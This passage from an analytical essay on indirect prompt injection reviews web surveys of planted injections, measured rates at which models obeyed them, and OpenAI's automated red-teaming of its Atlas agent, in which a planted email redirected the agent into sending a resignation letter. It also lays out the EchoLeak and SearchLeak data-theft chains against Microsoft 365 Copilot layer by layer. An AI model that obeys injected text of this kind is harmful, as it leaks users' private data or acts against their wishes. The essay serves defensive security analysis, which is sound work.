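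Google searched several editions of the same archive for *AI threats in the wild*, a post from April 2026. It matched phrases, used its Gemini model to assess each text in context, and then had people review the results. It found pranks, notes meant to improve AI summaries, search manipulation, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a few attempts at theft or destruction. The theft attempts were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the stronger methods that security researchers had published in 2025. The post gives no totals but reports that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace the number would triple in a year, although three months is a short period to project from.

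The security company Forcepoint also found both harmless and malicious injections, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. In 2024, Kaspersky searched for the same kind of wording and collected just under a thousand pages, including some aimed at recruiting software. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported the first case it had seen of injected text meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. That text had a specific target and was written for financial gain, which does not seem to be true of most injections in these surveys.

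### How often models obeyed the text

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. They asked 13 models to summarize 100 pages, each with a different injection. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. Small open models followed it in 4.2% of their runs, and the two closed commercial models in 0.6%.

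An agent that opened a million random pages would therefore encounter about ten injections and, at the closed models' rate, would probably follow none of them. Agents don't browse at random, though. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, but job listings and shopping sites had higher rates than other sites of similar popularity.

These results fit the claim that current models resist casual attacks, but they don't show that hierarchy training is the reason. Medium-sized open models complied with the attacks as rarely as the closed ones, and the researchers did not compare models before and after training. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

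The format of the page also affected compliance. Models complied with the injections 3.9% of the time when they received plain text, but 1.1% when they received a structured snapshot of the page as a browser would display it. Most of the injections were hidden from human readers, and converting a page to plain text removes the signs that they were hidden. Full HTML also gave a rate of 1.1%, but a fifth of those runs ended in an error because the page was too long for the model. The snapshots rarely caused errors, so they are better evidence that structure helps, and developers can keep that structure without retraining the model.

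All of these surveys are biased toward attacks that are easy to stop, because they search for well-known phrases and tend to miss injections worded differently. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found directly replace the model's task, but their list of phrases would seldom have matched subtler text. They present their count as a lower limit, since the search could also miss injections in other languages, in images, or on pages that show the injection only to AI agents.

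Most of the people who wrote the injections in the survey seem to be casual attackers. 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. About two thirds of the affected pages that the researchers could check in an archive already contained an injection a year earlier. Someone tuning an attack to a particular model would have had reason to change it more often.

### Attacks that read like office mail

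OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the most effective real attacks on its products increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible lies. Text that bluntly orders a model to change its task works less well than it used to, so attackers have started to supply a context in which the harmful step looks reasonable.

Its example is the 2025 email about an employee's details. The email worked in half of the tests in which the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails in depth and check every source on the company's process for new employees. A request that broad makes looking up an employee's record seem like part of the job. The page doesn't give the number of tests or the version of the model. The email came from researchers, so it is a demonstration rather than a known theft.

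The surveys and OpenAI's account are compatible, because the most common attacks need not be the most effective. A search for stock phrases would probably miss an email like this, and Common Crawl does not include private inboxes. Attackers may also have different aims in different places. The web surveys found almost no attempts to steal data, but OpenAI reports that attacks developed against ChatGPT are most often attempts to make it pass secrets from a conversation to a third party.

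OpenAI's response combines training with what security engineers call source-sink analysis. An attacker needs a way to influence the system (a source) and an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context (a sink). An email can be a source, and following a link can be a sink if the address contains private data. Hierarchy training reduces the source's influence, while Safe Url protects the sink by checking for information about to leave a conversation. OpenAI applies the same mechanism to page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser and to searches in its Deep Research tool.

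### Finding attacks on Atlas before others do

Atlas has an agent that can click and type on web pages as the user would. Fortune (2025) reported in October that several people had already used social media to show successful injections against it. Atlas limited the damage with a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's account credentials, and Watch Mode, which keeps the user involved while the agent works on sensitive sites.

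*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI improved the agent itself, using reinforcement learning to train a model to attack it. This model could test a draft attack in a simulator that predicted the agent's actions and reasoning, then revise the draft before committing to it. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email caused it to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead.

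OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also used the records of successful attacks to find ways to improve monitoring, the safety instructions given to the model, and other safeguards. This process can produce better attacks for training than a fixed list would, and OpenAI says the process uncovered strategies that had not appeared in its testing by humans or in outside reports.

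The post gives no attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped. OpenAI expects to stay ahead of outside attackers partly because its attacking model can see the agent's private reasoning. But in Kurakin and colleagues' tests, attackers gained far more from saving and reusing strategies that worked, which outsiders can also do, than from seeing the reasoning.

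### Three failed protections in one assistant

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security built a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from an organization's emails and files. One email from outside could cause Copilot to leak confidential information without the user clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, list three protections that failed:

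- a classifier that screened incoming text for injections did not recognize the email as one;
- a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers did not cover every format;
- a browser rule that allowed content only from approved addresses had approved a Microsoft service that could pass requests on to other addresses.

The model also followed the email, so whatever training it had received did not stop this attack either.

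The three protections failed for different reasons. The classifier and the model both had to interpret the same text and both got it wrong, the kind of overlap that critics of layering expect. The link filter and the browser rule were ordinary software. The filter had a gap in its coverage, and the rule was too permissive. EchoLeak is therefore weak evidence that language models fail together and better evidence that external controls also need testing. Restricting where data can go stops every attempt to send it elsewhere only if none of the approved destinations can relay it.

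The attack's history also shows that an attacker can defeat layers one at a time. Reddy and Gujral's timeline lists the bypasses as separate steps and includes more than one approach considered for the last. Each bypass took some effort, but the researchers could keep what already worked while they dealt with the next layer.

The design decision underlying all three failures was to place a stranger's email in the same Copilot context as the organization's internal files. Reddy and Gujral treat this as a breach of the principle of least privilege. Willison (2025) expects the same problem in any system that combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. In Reason's terms, that combination was a latent condition, because it meant that a gap in the link filter could expose confidential files, though it did not cause the gap.

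Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak vulnerability in May 2025, before it was publicly announced in June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing actual data theft from a production system, but its only known use was a demonstration by researchers.

A similar chain, SearchLeak, appeared in the same product in 2026, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published an analysis of it. Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical and has also fixed it. Unlike EchoLeak, it required the user to click a link. The weak points were the handling of text in the link, the cleaning of Copilot's answer before display, and, once again, the list of approved addresses. That list included another Microsoft service that could fetch content from an address the attacker chose, so the EchoLeak fix had evidently not removed every relay.

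The first weak point in SearchLeak was that text someone else had put in a link reached Copilot as if it were the user's own prompt. *When Context Gets Root* warns about this labeling fault, which better hierarchy training would not have corrected.

Both supporters and critics of defense in depth can cite these cases. Each theft required several protections to fail, so one sound list of approved addresses would have blocked it even after the model obeyed the attacker. But Microsoft had deployed several layers, and a small group of researchers got through them all. Neither incident shows how often the layers succeed, because attacks stopped at the first layer don't become case studies.

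### Attacks that nobody publishes

Judging a layer from its deployment requires knowing how many attacks reached it and how many it stopped. OpenAI does not publish how many thefts were attempted from ChatGPT, how many got past the agent, or how many of those Safe Url caught. Companies have reasons to keep such figures private, since publishing them could help attackers and embarrass the company.

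Successful attacks can also go unnoticed. An EchoLeak theft would have looked like a broken image to the user. The absence of known thefts is therefore only modest evidence that few have occurred.

Even a complete record of thefts would not show how strong a defense is, because the number of thefts depends on both how many people attack and how often they succeed. Suppose one company faces 1,000 skilled attackers a year, each with a 0.01% chance of success, and another faces one attacker a year with a 10% chance. Each company should expect one theft every ten years. But if the second company faced 1,000 such attackers, it would expect about 100 thefts a year.

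Google's explanation for the crude attacks it found suggests that the second case is realistic. Google argues that attackers consider whether an attack is worth the effort, that injection used to seem exotic and difficult, and that hijacked AI systems often could not carry out a malicious action reliably. It expects both the number and the quality of attacks to grow, because more capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers can now use agents to automate their own work. If it is right, recent years have been calm partly because attackers weren't interested, and developers can't credit all of that calm to their defenses.

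### What the agencies and developers advise

David C's December 2025 post for the National Cyber Security Centre assumes that a language model will sometimes be fooled. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone without its privileges tricks it into using them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to work out the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can use. His advice covers awareness among developers and managers, safeguards in the system's design, measures that make injection harder, and monitoring.

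Trained hierarchies are one measure that makes injection harder. Blocking known phrases is another, but David C puts little faith in it because an attacker can rephrase an order in endless ways. OWASP, which ranks prompt injection first among the risks to language model applications, does recommend filtering for known patterns, along with treating all outside content as untrusted.

The web surveys support OWASP less than they might seem to. A filter for 54 templates would catch 95% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, but they found those injections by searching for patterns, so a pattern filter was bound to do well on them. Such a filter is an easy way to block copied text, but it offers almost no protection against someone willing to rewrite it. It may also add very little to a trained model, which would probably have ignored most of the copied text anyway.

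The developers agree with the agencies that the problem will persist. Google writes in a post about its Workspace products that indirect injection can't be solved once and for all, and it combines more resistant models with defenses in the application. OpenAI compares injection to online scams and aims to keep making attacks harder. The developers and agencies differ mainly in their priorities. David C wants designers to focus more on limiting what the system can do, whereas OpenAI's post on Atlas is mostly about finding attacks and retraining the model.

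Limiting an agent's actions can make it less useful. David C relays a rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. According to The Record's report on the guidance, the rule's author conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents." A company that wants an assistant to read strangers' emails and act on them cannot follow the rule fully.

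David C fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many poorly protected websites had come to depend on databases, and safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Prompt injection may turn out worse, because website owners could eventually adopt a complete technical fix for SQL injection, and David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have one.

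### Is a 99% filter worthless?

Commenting on Google's use of automated attacks to test injection defenses, Willison wrote that in security a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless". An adversary will look for the remaining 1%, and a single successful attack is enough to expose private data.

The web survey helps to explain why a high percentage can mislead. A filter that stopped every injection Khodayari and colleagues found except the 13 attempts to steal data would still score 99.9%. An average over casual attacks is almost no evidence of how well a filter stops the rare ones that matter most, especially if the people behind the rare ones keep trying.

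But Willison's conclusion holds only if there is an adversary and a successful attack would be ruinous. When a stray sentence in a manual diverts a model, nobody is searching for a gap in the defense, so a defense that stops 99% of such accidents leaves only 1% of them. Most people who plant injections on the public web also seem to write one text and never revise it. Against a determined attacker, a partial defense helps mainly where failed attempts take substantial time or money or are likely to be noticed.

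Willison's analysis of EchoLeak also suggests where a partial defense makes sense. If a designer removes the way to send data out, an attacker who fools the model can still cause a false summary or a misfiled message. A user might reasonably accept a 1% chance of that from each attack, but a 1% chance of failure would be unacceptable if only the model's refusal kept a stranger from getting the company's files.

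### False confidence

A partial defense could even make a system less safe if people trust it too much. A company that reads that a model resists injection almost perfectly may stop reviewing the model's actions or give the model more access than it otherwise would, and so cancel the benefit of the training.

Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens. A good study would compare the permissions that organizations grant before and after they switch to a more resistant model, or after a developer publishes a lower attack success rate. The available evidence is indirect. David C warns buyers to beware of any product said to "stop" prompt injection, which suggests that he has seen such claims or expects them. OpenAI says it wants users to be able to trust Atlas's agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague, and people give trusted colleagues a lot of access.

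Overconfidence could also do harm even if permissions stay the same. OpenAI advises Atlas users to avoid broad requests, such as telling the agent to review their emails and take whatever action is needed, because wide latitude makes it easier for hidden text to influence the agent. The employee-data email worked half the time with a request that was nearly as broad. Users who trust an agent more will presumably write more such requests and so raise the attacker's chance of success.

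Defenders of training can reply that this objection applies to exaggerated claims and careless permissions, which a weaker model would not fix. Many organizations will give agents wide access however resistant the models are, because the access makes the agents useful. Removing hierarchy training would leave those organizations more exposed without making the cautious ones safer. The developers have also been fairly open about the limits of their training. In the post announcing the hardened version of Atlas, OpenAI also told users to stay logged out when a task didn't require their accounts and to check every confirmation request carefully.

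The reply is convincing about whether to train models, but it relies on warnings to keep users careful, and overconfident users are the least likely to follow them. A developer could address the objection by making cautious settings the default, so that an agent starts without access to the user's accounts and has to request it for each site. This would protect even users who had read only the headline about how well the new model resists attacks.
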